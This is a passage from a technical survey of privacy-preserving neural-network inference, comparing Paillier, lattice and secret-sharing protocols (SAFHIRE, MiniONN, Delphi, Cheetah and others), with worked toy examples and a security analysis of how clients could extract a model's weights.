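4. The client encrypts the results, which are the inputs to the next layer.

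In the toy example, the client decrypts 912 to get 14, applies ReLU, which leaves it unchanged, and sends a new encryption of 14. If the sum had been −2, the client would have sent an encryption of 0. Either way, the server receives a new ciphertext that looks random, so it learns no more from later layers than from the first.

Having the client decrypt and apply the activations requires only ordinary Paillier encryption. *GELU-Net* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) avoids fully homomorphic encryption on principle wherever Paillier is enough. The client can also compute any activation exactly because it has the numbers in the clear. This includes sigmoids, softmaxes and maximums, and even the products of two hidden values that attention requires. The client can also divide out the accumulated fixed-point scale and round, which the server can't do.

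The client's work also looks light. For a layer with 784 inputs and 300 neurons, the server does 235,200 multiplications by weights, while the client decrypts 300 sums and encrypts 300 results.

### What the Paillier systems measured

This idea is older than most private-inference research. Barni, Orlandi and Piva (2006), in *A Privacy Preserving Protocol for Neural-Network-Based Computation*, could protect either the weights alone or both the weights and the activation functions. They used multiparty computation, a general family of protocols for computing jointly on private data. Orlandi, Piva and Barni (2007), in *Oblivious Neural Network Computing via Homomorphic Encryption*, avoided multiparty computation and included precautions against a client that submits made-up numbers to learn the weights.

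*Enhancing Privacy in Remote Data Classification* (Piva, Orlandi and colleagues, 2008) describes what they believed was the first working implementation of a private neural-network classifier. They ran it on two laptops with a 1,024-bit key. One network, with 60 inputs and 12 hidden neurons, classified sonar echoes as coming from metal cylinders or rocks. To their surprise, the client did more work than the server, and its workload grew faster than the server's as they added hidden neurons.

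This is because the client's operations take much more computation than the server's. To encrypt, the client raises a number to an exponent as long as $n$, while the server's exponents are only as long as a weight. With a 2,048-bit $n$ and 16-bit weights, the client's exponent is 128 times as long. Without shortcuts, the client therefore does more work per neuron than the server unless the neuron has at least a few hundred inputs.

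Zhang and colleagues timed a single activation at 8.9 milliseconds, of which communication took 5, encryption and decryption 3.7, and the function itself 0.2. Squaring a number under fully homomorphic encryption, a crude substitute for an activation, took them 90.6 milliseconds. Their system took 85.5 seconds per image to run a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, with 98.9% accuracy. CryptoNets, a 2016 system that uses the squaring substitute, took 3,010 seconds, with 96.7% accuracy.

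But ResNet-20, a small image network by current standards, applies about 188,000 ReLUs to a 32-by-32 image. At 3.7 milliseconds per activation, the client would spend nearly 12 minutes on cryptography for one image.

In 2024 Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *PP-Stream*, spread a Paillier protocol of this kind over up to nine servers with 24 cores each, which cut the waiting time by 96.5% compared with a centralised version. For their largest networks, which had 13 to 19 layers, six of the servers acted as the provider and three as the client. Few hospitals have three servers to spare for this, and a phone could not replace them.

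### A faster hybrid

*Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025) describes SAFHIRE, a system that keeps the round trip but replaces Paillier with a lattice-based scheme that packs many numbers into one ciphertext. In each round, the server unpacks the client's ciphertexts, computes the weighted sums and packs the results. The client decrypts them, applies ReLU and rounds the outputs to a few bits for the next layer.

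Lattice ciphertexts contain noise that grows with every operation. A server that never returns them to the client has to reduce the noise under encryption, which is called bootstrapping. This took 63% to 82% of the running time in Orion, the fully encrypted system that Biswas and colleagues used for comparison. In SAFHIRE, the client's decryption removes the noise once per layer, so the server doesn't need bootstrapping.

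They ran both systems on a single processor thread and assumed a slow connection of 1.25 megabytes per second. The bit counts below are the precision of the weighted sums.

| Network and image size | Orion | SAFHIRE, 8 bits | SAFHIRE, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 32 × 32 | 867 s | 114 s | 189 s |
| ResNet-18, 64 × 64 | 1,254 s | 452 s | 739 s |
| ResNet-34, 224 × 224 | 10,820 s | 3,164 s | 5,298 s |

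The reported speed-up of "up to 7.6×" is the 8-bit result for the smallest network, while the main accuracy comparison covers 12 and 16 bits. On the largest images, ResNet-34 was right 70.2% of the time with 16-bit sums but only 49.5% with 12-bit sums, so a fair figure for that network is about 2×.

This time the client has little to compute. For ResNet-18 it took 0.3 to 5.7 seconds, while the server took 6 to 21 minutes. SAFHIRE also outperformed Concrete-ML, an open-source library that can also leave the activations to the client. With 32 threads, SAFHIRE's computing time was up to 7.4 times shorter, and for ResNet-18 it exchanged 0.5 GB, compared with 23 GB for Concrete-ML.

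### 785 queries

All of these systems reveal to the client the weighted sums of hidden layers, which it would not see if a trusted third party ran the computation. The 785 queries that recover a linear model with 784 weights and a bias can therefore recover a whole layer, because each query returns one sum for every neuron. With 300 neurons, the client can learn 235,500 weights and biases.

A semi-honest client, which follows the protocol, can do this by keeping its records and solving a system of linear equations. Each image adds one equation per neuron, so any 785 images are enough if no image's equation follows from the others. Piva and colleagues knew of the problem and remarked that work on private computation often neglects it.

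The client can extract the deeper layers in the same runs as the first. It supplies the inputs to every layer, so in a single run it can send a different test vector to each. If no layer has more than 784 inputs, 785 runs reveal the whole network. Because the client sees every layer's sums, it can treat each layer as a separate linear model. Joye and Petitcolas judged networks harder to extract than linear models because of their complexity, but that holds only for a client who sees just the predictions.

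Zhang and colleagues calculated a similar number for their own system, in which clients train the network together. The weights change at every step by amounts that the client knows except for one constant, so the client can recover the weights of a layer of $m$ neurons after $m + 2$ steps. To prevent this, the server moves on to another client after a random number of steps below that limit.

A cap of that kind wouldn't stop a client who cheats, because one Paillier message is large enough to hold many weights. Suppose a neuron has the weights 2 and 4 and no bias, and the client sends 1 and 10 as its inputs. The sum is 2 + 40 = 42, and the client can read both weights from the digits. The server can't tell that 10 is not a legitimate pixel. With a 2,048-bit modulus and 16-bit weights, one sum can hold 127 weights. One query for the biases and seven more would reveal all 784 weights of every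 neuron. SAFHIRE's messages have at most 16 bits, which prevents this attack.

If the weights leak, the protocol has no purpose, because the provider could send the client the network and let it compute the prediction itself. The input would never leave the client's machine. The client would also save time, since an ordinary laptop runs ResNet-18 on a small image in a fraction of a second.

### Shuffling the neurons

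The most common defence is for the server to return each layer's sums in a random order and undo the shuffle when the activations come back. This works because ReLU and the sigmoid act on each number separately. Piva and colleagues rearranged the network for each run. Biswas and colleagues shuffle every layer but the last, as do Liu and colleagues, who put the client's chance of guessing the order of $P$ numbers at $1/P!$, with $P$ as high as 8,192.

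But the client doesn't have to guess. Biswas and colleagues themselves describe an attack that recovers the weights from shuffled sums. Take a layer with two inputs and two neurons, and let the client send five queries:

| Client's input | Sums received, in random order |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3, 1 |
| (1, 0) | 3, 8 |
| (2, 0) | 13, 5 |
| (0, 1) | 4, 5 |
| (0, 2) | 9, 5 |

The biases are 1 and 3. As one input goes from 0 to 1 to 2, each neuron's sum changes in equal steps. For the neuron with bias 1, the only sequences that fit are 1, 3, 5 for the first input and 1, 5, 9 for the second, so its weights are 2 and 4. The neuron with bias 3 gives 3, 8, 13 and 3, 4, 5, so its weights are 5 and 1. For 784 inputs, the attack takes 1,569 queries instead of 785.

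Biswas and colleagues consider this only a partial success for the client, which still doesn't know the order of the neurons, and 512 neurons have 512! possible orders. But someone who wants a working copy doesn't need to know the order, because reordering the hidden neurons and the next layer's weights in the same way leaves the network's function unchanged.

The client still has to find those matching weights in the next layer, but from the second layer on, a second shuffle hides which neuron each of its numbers will reach. According to Biswas and colleagues, the client can then learn only which weights occur in the layer and how often.

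This assumes that the client can't work out the shuffle, but a client that has already recovered the first layer can. When it sends (1, 0), it expects the sums 3 and 8. If 8 arrives first, the neuron with bias 3 is in first place. The client then returns 1 for that neuron and 0 for the other. The server restores the order and computes the second layer's weights for that one neuron, plus the biases. The second layer is now as exposed as the first was, and the client can move on to the third. Neurons with equal sums, which are common in low-precision convolutional networks, would slow this down, but it's hard to see why they would stop it.

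A client that sends only ordinary inputs learns less, but it still learns something. Shuffling a layer's sums doesn't change their total, which is an affine function of the input, so after 785 ordinary queries the client knows the sum of each pixel's weights over all neurons. Liu and colleagues assume this kind of client and acknowledge that shuffled values leak some information. They measured the statistical dependence that remained after shuffling and found that shuffling worked best for larger networks.

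### Dummy neurons, flipped signs and hidden activations

Joye and Petitcolas credit Barni and colleagues with another suggestion, adding dummy neurons. Piva and colleagues placed the real neurons in a larger grid and filled the empty places with fake ones that had random weights and whose outputs no real neuron used. The client learns only an upper limit on the network's size. This protects the network's shape but not what it can do, since a client that copies the whole grid, fakes included, still gets the right answers. The client also has to decrypt and encrypt for every fake neuron. Going from five to 25 times as many hidden neurons as the sonar network needed raised its traffic from 153 to 579 kilobytes.

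Piva and colleagues also hid from the client whether a sum was positive or negative. Because the sigmoid satisfies $\sigma(-a) = 1 - \sigma(a)$, the server can flip the sign of a sum at random, let the client compute $\sigma(-a)$, and subtract the result from 1 under encryption. The same method works for ReLU, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$ and the server already holds an encryption of $a$.

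The client still sees the absolute value of the sum. If the absolute values for the inputs 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 3 and 5, then the neuron has either bias 1 and weight 2 or bias −1 and weight −2. A sigmoid neuron with all its signs reversed outputs 1 minus the original value, and the next layer's weights and biases can compensate for that, so a client copying the network can use either version.

The provider may also want to hide which activation function each neuron uses, as Barni and colleagues did at their second level of protection and Orlandi and colleagues did a year later. One way is for the client to apply several candidate functions to every sum and return all the results, and for the server to use only the one it needs. The client then has to encrypt several results per sum, and the weights are no better protected because the client still sees the sums. If each layer uses a single function,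 a client that knows the weights has only a few combinations of functions to test against the predictions.

### Noise

Biswas and colleagues also looked at noise as a defence. Their packing step adds a little random noise to each sum, and they prove that if this noise gives individual sums some protection, shuffling strengthens it. They measure the protection by differential privacy, a formal limit on how much an output can reveal about any one secret value.

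The condition is the weak point, because the noise they observed stays within the margin that decryption rounds away, so the client gets the exact sum. They accept this, and distinguish exact inference, where only shuffling protects the weights, from noisy inference, where the server adds enough extra noise to change the sums and the predictions get worse. They leave measuring how much worse to future work.

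If the client can repeat a query and the server draws new noise each time, averaging a hundred answers also makes the error from the extra noise about ten times smaller. A cheating Paillier client can get a similar benefit from one query by sending 1,000 instead of 1, which makes the weight's contribution to the sum a thousand times larger without changing the noise. Noise large enough to hide the sum completely would prevent both attacks, but the client would then apply ReLU to a meaningless number unless the two parties could compute the activation with the noise still in place.

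## Second answer: client and server compute the activations together on masked values

A server can hide a layer's sum completely by adding a random number drawn from the whole message range. The client then learns nothing about the sum from the number it decrypts, and the server knows only the random number it added. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how two parties can compute on a value split between them like this. Many private-inference systems since 2017 have used such methods for the activations and homomorphic encryption for the weighted sums.

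### One layer, step by step

In this example, the toy neuron has weights 2 and −4 and a bias of 1. With inputs 3 and 2, its sum is 6 − 8 + 1 = −1, which is 34 modulo 35, and ReLU should output 0.

1. The server computes an encryption of 34 as before. It picks a random mask between 0 and 34, say 20, adds a fresh encryption of it, and sends the result to the client.
2. The client decrypts 34 + 20 = 54, which is 19 modulo 35.
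3. The server keeps −20, which is 15. The two parties now hold additive shares of the sum, meaning two numbers that look random separately and add up to the hidden value: 19 + 15 = 34.
4. The parties run a joint protocol on 19 and 15. It gives the client 8 and the server 27, which are shares of the activation, because 8 + 27 = 35, or 0 modulo 35.
5. The client encrypts 8 and sends it. The server adds 27 under encryption and holds an encryption of 0, the neuron's input to the next layer.

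After the last layer the server skips the mask, and the client decrypts the prediction.

The client learns nothing about the weights from the masked value 19, because for every possible sum there is exactly one mask that would have produced 19, and all masks are equally likely. The 785 queries that recover a layer from its unmasked sums fail here, since each query adds a new unknown mask along with its equation.

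The client still learns the predictions, and could train a copy of the network on them. Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan (2018), in *GAZELLE*, consider this a minor threat if the provider caps the number of queries. They argue that a client with a few hundred answers has a small labelled dataset, which it could also have got by paying an expert to label its images. That seems right for a hospital with radiologists on staff, but less so where the network gives answers that no expert could.

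### Two ways to compute a ReLU on shares

Step 4 has to add 19 and 15, subtract 35 if the total is 35 or more, replace the result with 0 if it is above 17 (the negative half of the range), and subtract the server's new random share, 27. This would take a few hundred logic gates, which the parties can turn into a garbled circuit.

Suppose the server prepares the circuit and the client evaluates it. For every wire, the server draws two random strings, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. For each AND gate, it makes a table with four rows, one per combination of inputs. Each row contains the string for the gate's output on that combination, encrypted under the two corresponding input strings. The server then shuffles the rows. Anyone who holds one string for each input wire can decrypt exactly one row, which gives them the output string without revealing whether it stands for 0 or 1.

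The client needs the strings for the five bits of its 19. It can't ask for them openly without revealing the 19, and the server can't send both strings for each bit, because the client could then run the circuit on any share. The client collects one string of each pair by oblivious transfer, and the server sends the strings for its own numbers directly. The client then works through the tables gate by gate. The server reveals which bit each string stands for only for the final wires, which lets the client read off the result, 8.

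With standard techniques, each AND gate requires 32 bytes of traffic and XOR gates require none. A ReLU on 32-bit shares takes eight operations (additions, comparisons and selections), each using about one AND gate per bit. That is roughly 250 AND gates, or 8 kilobytes, per ReLU, and about 1.5 GB for the 188,000 ReLUs of ResNet-20.

The parties can also build the comparison from oblivious transfers instead of a circuit. If the server holds 15, it knows that the hidden sum is negative exactly when the client's share lies between 3 and 19. Finding the sign therefore means comparing a number the client knows with thresholds the server knows. If the numbers are small, one transfer is enough for each comparison. The server writes down the answer for every number the client might hold, flips all the answers if a secret coin comes up heads, and lets the client pick the entry for its own number.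 The client now has one bit and the server has the coin, and the answer is yes exactly when the two differ. The parties split longer numbers into short digits, compare them digit by digit, and combine the shared bits with more transfers.

Modulo 35 this takes two comparisons, one with 3 and one with 20. Modulo a power of two, one comparison is enough, because the top bit of a number gives its sign and the parties only need to work together to find out whether the lower bits of their shares produce a carry. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) report in *Cheetah* that a power-of-two modulus cuts traffic by 40% to 60% compared with a prime one.

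The parties then have to keep the sum or replace it by 0, without either of them knowing which. Let the "keep" bit be 1 for a non-negative sum. Here it is 0, and the parties hold it as two bits, say 1 and 1, whose XOR is 0. They run one oblivious transfer in each direction:

- The client picks a random 10 and offers two messages: 19 − 10 = 9, in case the server's bit is 0, and 0 − 10 = 25, in case it is 1. The server's bit is 1, so it takes 25.
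- The server picks a random 2 and offers 15 − 2 = 13 and 0 − 2 = 33. The client's bit is also 1, so it takes 33.

The client adds 10 and 33 to get 8, and the server adds 2 and 25 to get 27. These results are the output shares from step 4.

Garbled circuits need fewer but longer messages than oblivious transfers, and the transfers' messages have become much shorter. Parties have long been able to use fast symmetric encryption to stretch a few slow transfers into millions, each of which takes at least 128 bits of traffic. A newer technique, silent oblivious transfer, lets them generate millions of random transfers almost entirely by local computation, and converting a random transfer into a useful one takes only a few bits of traffic. By Huang and colleagues' formulas, comparing two 32-bit numbers takes up to 568 bytes in CrypTFlow2, the leading system of 2020, and less than 44 in their own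 system.

### Rounding without seeing the number

The joint protocol also has to keep fixed-point numbers from growing too large. Each multiplication by a weight increases the scale, and shares of 32 or 41 bits, unlike Paillier messages, are too small to hold that growth over many layers. The parties therefore have to divide by the scale after each linear layer, a step called truncation.

The parties can get the wrong result if each divides its own share, with the server treating its share as a negative number. Suppose they want to divide the value 12, shared modulo 35, by 4. If the client holds 19 and the server 28, which is −7 modulo 35, the client rounds 19/4 down to 4, the server rounds −7/4 to −1, and 4 − 1 = 3 is correct. But if the client holds 5 and the server 7, which is −28 modulo 35, they get 1 − 7 = −6. The method fails whenever the client's share is smaller than the hidden value.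 Since that share is random, this happens with probability 12/35 in this example.

A larger modulus makes such failures rare, but a network performs many truncations. The earlier system Delphi uses 41-bit shares, so about one truncation in 500,000 fails. Huang and colleagues calculate that the first layer of ResNet-50, with its 800,000 truncations, would contain at least one wildly wrong number 78% of the time, and the error would spread through the later layers. Local division also makes the answer off by one about half the time, but this error is harmless.

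CrypTFlow2 removed both errors with a joint protocol, and truncation made up more than half of its traffic. Huang and colleagues found in experiments that off-by-one errors barely affect the predictions even of large networks, so they remove only the large errors. They also truncate after the ReLU instead of before it, which simplifies the protocol because the parties then know that the number isn't negative. For 32-bit shares with 12 fractional bits, their formulas give 52 bytes per truncation instead of 833.

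### Paillier in this role

Everything so far works with Paillier encryption, and *SwaNN* (Tillem, Bozdemir and Önen, 2020) describes a system built that way. A Paillier message has 2,048 bits, and running a ReLU protocol on shares of that size would be impractical. The server therefore masks each sum with a random number only somewhat longer than the sum, so that the total never wraps around modulo $n$. The masked sum still hides the real one, except with negligible probability. Both parties then convert what they hold into 32-bit shares.

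For networks that square their sums instead of applying ReLU, Tillem and colleagues also give a protocol that needs nothing but Paillier. The server sends the client the masked sum $x + r$, the client squares it and returns an encryption of the square, and the server removes what the mask added:

$$(x+r)^2 - r^2 - 2rx = x^2.$$

The server knows $r$, so $r^2$ is a constant and $2rx$ is a constant times an encrypted number. With $x = 34$, which represents −1 modulo 35, and $r = 20$, the client receives $x + r$ as 19, squares it and gets 361, or 11 modulo 35. The server subtracts $r^2 \equiv 15$ and $2rx \equiv 30$, which leaves −34, or 1 modulo 35, the square of −1.

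Attention requires products of two different hidden values, and the same approach computes them. Suppose the parties hold 3 as 10 + 28 and 2 as 4 + 33, modulo 35, with the client's share first each time. Multiplying out gives four terms. The client computes $10 \cdot 4$ alone and the server computes $28 \cdot 33$ alone. For the two mixed terms, $10 \cdot 33$ and $28 \cdot 4$, the client sends encryptions of 10 and 4. The server multiplies them by 33 and 28 respectively, which Paillier allows because the server knows both of those numbers, then adds a mask and returns the result.

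Tillem and colleagues timed their system on a handwritten-digit network with two activation layers. It took 30 seconds per image when squaring used Paillier alone. Squaring on shares cut this to 10 seconds, with 1.73 MB of traffic. About 6 of those 10 seconds went into the weighted sums, the operation Paillier is supposed to be well suited to.

Joye and Petitcolas went the other way and computed the ReLU itself with additively homomorphic encryption, in one round trip per hidden layer. They start from the fact that a sum is negative exactly when the masked sum is smaller than the mask. In the toy case the client holds 19 and the server 20. The server encrypts the bits of 20 under a key of its own and sends them along with the masked sum. The client then computes, for each bit position,

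$$h_i = c_i - s_i + 1 + \sum_{j>i} (c_j \oplus s_j),$$

where $c_i$ are its own bits, $s_i$ the server's encrypted ones, and $\oplus$ is XOR. Since the client knows $c_j$, the XOR is either $s_j$ or $1 - s_j$, so the whole expression is affine in the encrypted bits. It equals 0 only at a position where the client has a 0, the server has a 1, and all higher bits agree, and such a position exists exactly when the client's number is smaller.

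| | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Server's 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_i$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The client multiplies every $h_i$ by a random number, shuffles them and sends them back, and the server checks whether any of them decrypts to 0. The client randomly chooses beforehand whether to test for "smaller" or "larger", so the server doesn't learn the sign from this check. An extra term handles ties. Each party then holds one bit of the answer. The client also returns two re-randomised ciphertexts, one of the masked sum and one of 0, in an order that depends on that choice. The server picks the one its own bit selects and subtracts the mask, using an encrypted 0 or 1 that cancels the subtraction if it picked the 0.

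By their estimate, a layer of 30 neurons requires about 3.4 MB this way, or 114 KB per ReLU, compared with 1 KB if the client decrypts the sums. Much of this data is due to their high precision, which makes the sums 111 bits long. They also offer a version that needs 2 KB per ReLU, in which the client sees $\lambda x + \mu$ for a random $\lambda$ and a smaller random $\mu$. But a large $x$ tends to produce a large number, so the client learns something about the size of $x$, and they advise using this version with care.

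### Why lattice ciphertexts took over the linear part

Juvekar and colleagues concluded that, even for additions alone, encryption based on lattices far outperforms Paillier. Its security rests on a problem called Ring-LWE, learning with errors over polynomials. A ciphertext is a pair of polynomials $(b, a)$ with $N$ coefficients each, where $N$ is a power of two such as 4,096. Coefficients wrap around modulo a number $q$, and $X^N$ counts as −1, so products never grow longer than $N$ coefficients. To encrypt a polynomial $m$ with coefficients modulo a smaller number $p$, the client draws a random $a$ and a polynomial $e$ with small random coefficients, the noise, and computes

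$$b = \tfrac{q}{p}\,m + e - a\cdot s.$$

The secret key $s$ also has small coefficients. The Ring-LWE assumption is that nobody without $s$ can tell $e - a \cdot s$ from a random polynomial, so this term hides the message much as the $n$-th power does in Paillier. To decrypt, the client computes $b + a\cdot s$, divides by $q/p$ and rounds, which removes the noise.

An example with a single coefficient shows how the noise grows. Let $q = 1000$ and $p = 10$, so the scale is 100. With $s = 1$, $a = 321$ and noise 3, the message 7 gives $b = 700 + 3 - 321 = 382$. Decryption yields 382 + 321 = 703, which rounds to 7. If the server multiplies both parts by a weight of 4, decryption gives 2,812, or 812 modulo 1000. This rounds to 8, which is correct because 4 × 7 = 28 is 8 modulo 10. The multiplication also increases the noise from 3 to 12, and if the noise reaches 50, half the scale, the answer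 may be wrong.

As in SAFHIRE, the client decrypts after every layer and then encrypts afresh, so noise has little chance to build up that far. The noise can still reveal the weights, though. The client chose the 3 itself, so on finding 12 it can conclude that the weight was 4. This resembles the leak through Paillier's random factor, and the server can also fix it by adding something random. Usually that is much larger noise, but Huang and colleagues instead draw the mask from the full range of $q$, so that it hides the noise too. In the example, the server might add 437 to 812, which makes 1,249, or 249 modulo 1,000. The client decodes 2, the server keeps −4 (from 437, rounded), and 2 − 4 = −2 is 8 modulo 10. The client's 249, including its noise, is uniformly random. With this method, the shares may occasionally be off by one.

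What makes these large objects economical is packing, since one ciphertext carries $N$ numbers. Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 values, and assume a 2,048-bit Paillier key and a lattice modulus $q$ of 109 bits:

| Encryption | Values per ciphertext | Ciphertexts | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paillier | 1 | 150,528 | 77 MB |
| Paillier, packed | 28 | 5,376 | 2.8 MB |
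| Ring-LWE | 4,096 | 37 | 4.1 MB |

As the middle row shows, size is not the only thing that matters. Tillem and colleagues pack several values into one Paillier message by giving each value its own stretch of bits plus a safety margin (28 values would fit with 32-bit values and a 40-bit margin). But raising a packed ciphertext to a power multiplies every packed value by the same weight, and the server can't move a value to another position. They therefore pack only the finished sums, which spares the client most of its decryptions. The server's arithmetic is also slow, because adding two encrypted numbers means multiplying integers thousands of bits long, while adding lattice ciphertexts takes only ordinary additions. Juvekar and colleagues chose a 60-bit $q$ so that each coefficient would fit into one machine word.

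The server works with values in slots. For a suitable prime $p$, a polynomial with $N$ coefficients is equivalent to a list of $N$ numbers, and the server can add lists, multiply them entry by entry with its own numbers, and rotate them. Suppose two neurons have the weights (2, −4) and (5, 1), and the encrypted input is (3, 2). The server arranges the weights by diagonals, as (2, 1) and (−4, 5). It multiplies the first by (3, 2), which gives (6, 2), and the second by the rotated input (2, 3), which gives (−8, 15). Adding the two lists gives (−2, 17), so one ciphertext holds both neurons' sums. Multiplying row by row would put each sum in its own ciphertext, and the traffic would grow with the number of neurons.

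Rotations are the expensive part, about 30 times as costly as a multiplication according to a measurement that Huang and colleagues cite. They avoid them by placing numbers directly in the coefficients and letting polynomial multiplication do the adding. The input (3, 2) becomes $3 + 2X$, and the weights (2, −4), in reverse order, become $-4 + 2X$. The product is

$$(3 + 2X)(-4 + 2X) = -12 - 2X + 4X^2,$$

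and the coefficient of $X$ is the weighted sum, $3\cdot 2 + 2\cdot(-4) = -2$. The −12 and the 4 are by-products, which the server has to withhold or mask because they would reveal the weights. Convolutions work the same way.

### From MiniONN to Cheetah

*Oblivious Neural Network Predictions via MiniONN Transformations* (2017) presents a method that converts any trained network, layer by layer, into a protocol on shares, with little or no loss of accuracy. Providers do not have to retrain their networks, as they did for CryptoNets, which replaced the activation functions with squaring. MiniONN uses homomorphic encryption only for preparation, before the client has an input.

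The slow part of a linear layer can run on random numbers before there is any scan to analyze. The client picks random numbers 11 and 6 and sends their encryptions. Working on the encrypted values, the server applies its weights to get $2\cdot 11 - 4\cdot 6 = -2$, subtracts a random 14, and returns the result, −16, which is 19 modulo 35. The client decrypts and stores it. When the scan arrives with the values 3 and 2, the client sends $3 - 11 = -8$ and $2 - 6 = -4$ unencrypted, and the server computes $2\cdot(-8) - 4\cdot(-4) + 1 + 14 = 15$. The parties now hold 19 and 15, the same shares as in the walk-through, and the linear layer took only a few ordinary multiplications in this online phase. The two numbers the client sent are uniformly random, so they reveal nothing about the scan.

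A year later, Juvekar and colleagues moved the encryption back online and still cut both traffic and time. On a network for small colour images, online traffic fell from MiniONN's 6.2 GB to 0.3 GB, and the time on a local network fell from 72 seconds to 3.6. Their main contribution was a rule for dividing the work. Homomorphic encryption is best for computations that are large compared with their inputs but don't multiply hidden values in succession, such as matrix products. Garbled circuits are best when the circuit grows only in proportion to the input, as with ReLU. The fast packed matrix products described above made this division worthwhile. Their protocol also hides more of the network than MiniONN does, including the size of the filters and which layers are convolutions, but not the number of layers or their widths.

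In *Delphi* (2020), Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues combined the two. They kept the packed lattice encryption but ran it offline on random inputs, as in the example with 11 and 6, and also prepared the garbled circuits offline. They replaced some of a network's ReLUs with quadratic functions, which take less work to compute on shares. They reported predictions 22 times faster than the best earlier system.

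The client can use each set of random numbers only once. If it sent $x - 11$ today and $x' - 11$ tomorrow, the server could subtract one from the other and learn how the two scans differ. Every prediction therefore needs its own offline preparation, and the client has to store the results, including the garbled circuits. This suits a hospital that prepares at night and analyzes scans during the day, but a patient with one urgent scan has to wait for both phases.

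Huang and colleagues set out to reduce total computation and communication instead. Their linear layers use no rotations. Common methods for fast rotations weaken security and require longer polynomials to compensate, so avoiding rotations also lets them halve the polynomial length from 8,192 to 4,096. Packing by coefficients also works with shares modulo a power of two, whereas slots require a prime. Earlier systems had to choose between fast matrix products and efficient comparisons. With silent oblivious transfer and the more efficient truncation added, ResNet-50 took under 2.5 minutes and 2.3 GB of communication over a simulated long-distance connection, compared with about 15 minutes and 30 GB for CrypTFlow2.

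### What changed in 2026

Even in *Cheetah*, the shares are modulo a power of two but the ciphertext modulus $q$ is built from primes, because the number-theoretic transform, the standard fast method for multiplying polynomials, needs primes of a special form. Jeong and colleagues replaced $q$ by $2^{54}$, with messages modulo $2^{30}$ and polynomials of length 2,048. That rules out the usual fast multiplication on the server, but they argue that a convolution doesn't need it. The server can take one weight at a time, multiply the whole ciphertext by it, shift the result to the right position and add everything up. In the small example, that means adding $-4\cdot(3+2X)$ and $2X\cdot(3+2X)$, which gives the same polynomial as before. Only the client still has to multiply two long polynomials, when it decrypts, and it uses a prime of its own that never appears in a message. The method is slower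 than *Cheetah* on some layers with very small images and hundreds of channels.

The change of modulus also removes the truncation protocol, because the server can now truncate the ciphertext itself. For example, in decimal, let $q = 10{,}000$ and $p = 100$, and let the ciphertext $b = 9382$, $a = 4321$ encrypt the message 37 under the key $s = 1$ with noise 3. To divide the message by 10, the server drops the last digit of both parts, leaving 938 and 432. The client adds them to get 1,370, which is 370 modulo 1000. It divides by 10 and rounds, which removes the noise and gives 37, and only then drops the last digit to get 3. If the client rounded and truncated in one step, a little noise could push a message of 40 down to 39.9, and the result would be 3 instead of 4. Truncating the ciphertext this way requires the scale $q/p$ to be divisible by the factor that the server removes, which is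 guaranteed when the moduli are powers of two and impossible when they are products of odd primes.

Jeong and colleagues prove that the result is exact as long as the noise stays below a bound, and in their networks it stays well below. The sums are already truncated when the parties compute the ReLU, so the comparison also runs on shorter numbers, 21 bits instead of 30. Earlier hybrid systems computed the ReLU on the longer numbers and then needed a separate truncation step. For transformers, the method covers multiplication by fixed weight matrices, but the softmax and the products of hidden queries and keys still need their own protocols.

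*OptiPrime* concerns a different source of waste in *Cheetah*, the by-products in the ciphertexts the server returns. For a convolution with 256 input and 256 output channels on a 14-by-14 image, the client sends 8 ciphertexts of length 8,192 and gets 256 back. Each returned ciphertext contains 196 useful numbers, all from one channel, and the rest are by-products. Faster server hardware doesn't reduce the number of ciphertexts sent. An accelerator chip made *Cheetah* only 1.37 times faster overall, because most of the remaining time went into sending ciphertexts.

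The new protocol arranges the inputs so that the useful coefficients land at regular intervals, such as every fourth position, and then cancels the rest. Suppose only the 5 in $5 + 7X + 3X^2 + 9X^3$ is useful. The server can replace $X$ by $X^{N+1}$ under encryption, which flips the sign of every odd power and gives $5 - 7X + 3X^2 - 9X^3$. Adding the two polynomials leaves $10 + 6X^2$. A similar substitution flips the sign of $X^2$, and adding again leaves 20, the useful coefficient times a known factor of 4. The server can then shift other cleaned ciphertexts into the gaps and send 8 ciphertexts instead of 256.

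These substitutions are the coefficient version of the rotations that Huang and colleagues had worked to avoid, and a naive implementation of this layer would need 1,280 of them. But substituting in a product gives the same result as substituting in both factors and then multiplying. The server therefore applies the substitutions to the 8 incoming ciphertexts and, in advance, to its own weights. With some regrouping, it needs only 10. The prepared weights would take up over a thousand times more memory, nearly all of it zeros, so the server stores only the nonzero blocks and expands them just before use.

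Both 2026 protocols still need the client throughout the computation. For every layer, the client has to encrypt its shares, decrypt a masked result and help compute each ReLU, so if it loses its connection partway through, it gets no prediction.

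## Third answer: replace the activations with polynomials

If the server computes the activations alone, the client can go offline after sending its input. The client also never sees the hidden layers' sums, so it can't use them to recover the weights. This requires an encryption scheme that can multiply encrypted numbers together, and activations that use only addition and multiplication, which are polynomials. ReLU is not a polynomial, but *Crypto-Nets* (2014) argued that this matters little in theory, because the usual activation functions are continuous and polynomials can approximate them as closely as desired when the inputs stay within fixed bounds.

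### Multiplying two lattice ciphertexts

Most work of this kind uses CKKS, a lattice scheme for approximate arithmetic. Its ciphertexts are pairs $(b, a)$ like those of the previous section, but the client multiplies a number $m$ by a scale $\Delta$ and lets the noise $e$ sit in the last digits, so that

$$b + a\cdot s = \Delta m + e.$$

Decryption doesn't remove the noise, which becomes a small error in the answer. To multiply two ciphertexts, the server multiplies their decryption formulas:

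$$(b_1 + a_1s)(b_2 + a_2s) = b_1b_2 + (a_1b_2 + a_2b_1)\,s + a_1a_2\,s^2.$$

The server doesn't know $s$, but it can compute the three coefficients. In a toy version with a single coefficient, suppose the modulus is 100,000, the scale is 100 and the key is $s = 2$. The client encrypts 3 as (61, 120), which decrypts to 301, and 2 as (112, 45), which decrypts to 202.

1. The server computes the coefficients 6,832, 16,185 and 5,400. They encrypt the product, since $6{,}832 + 2\cdot 16{,}185 + 4\cdot 5{,}400 = 60{,}802 = 301\cdot 202$.
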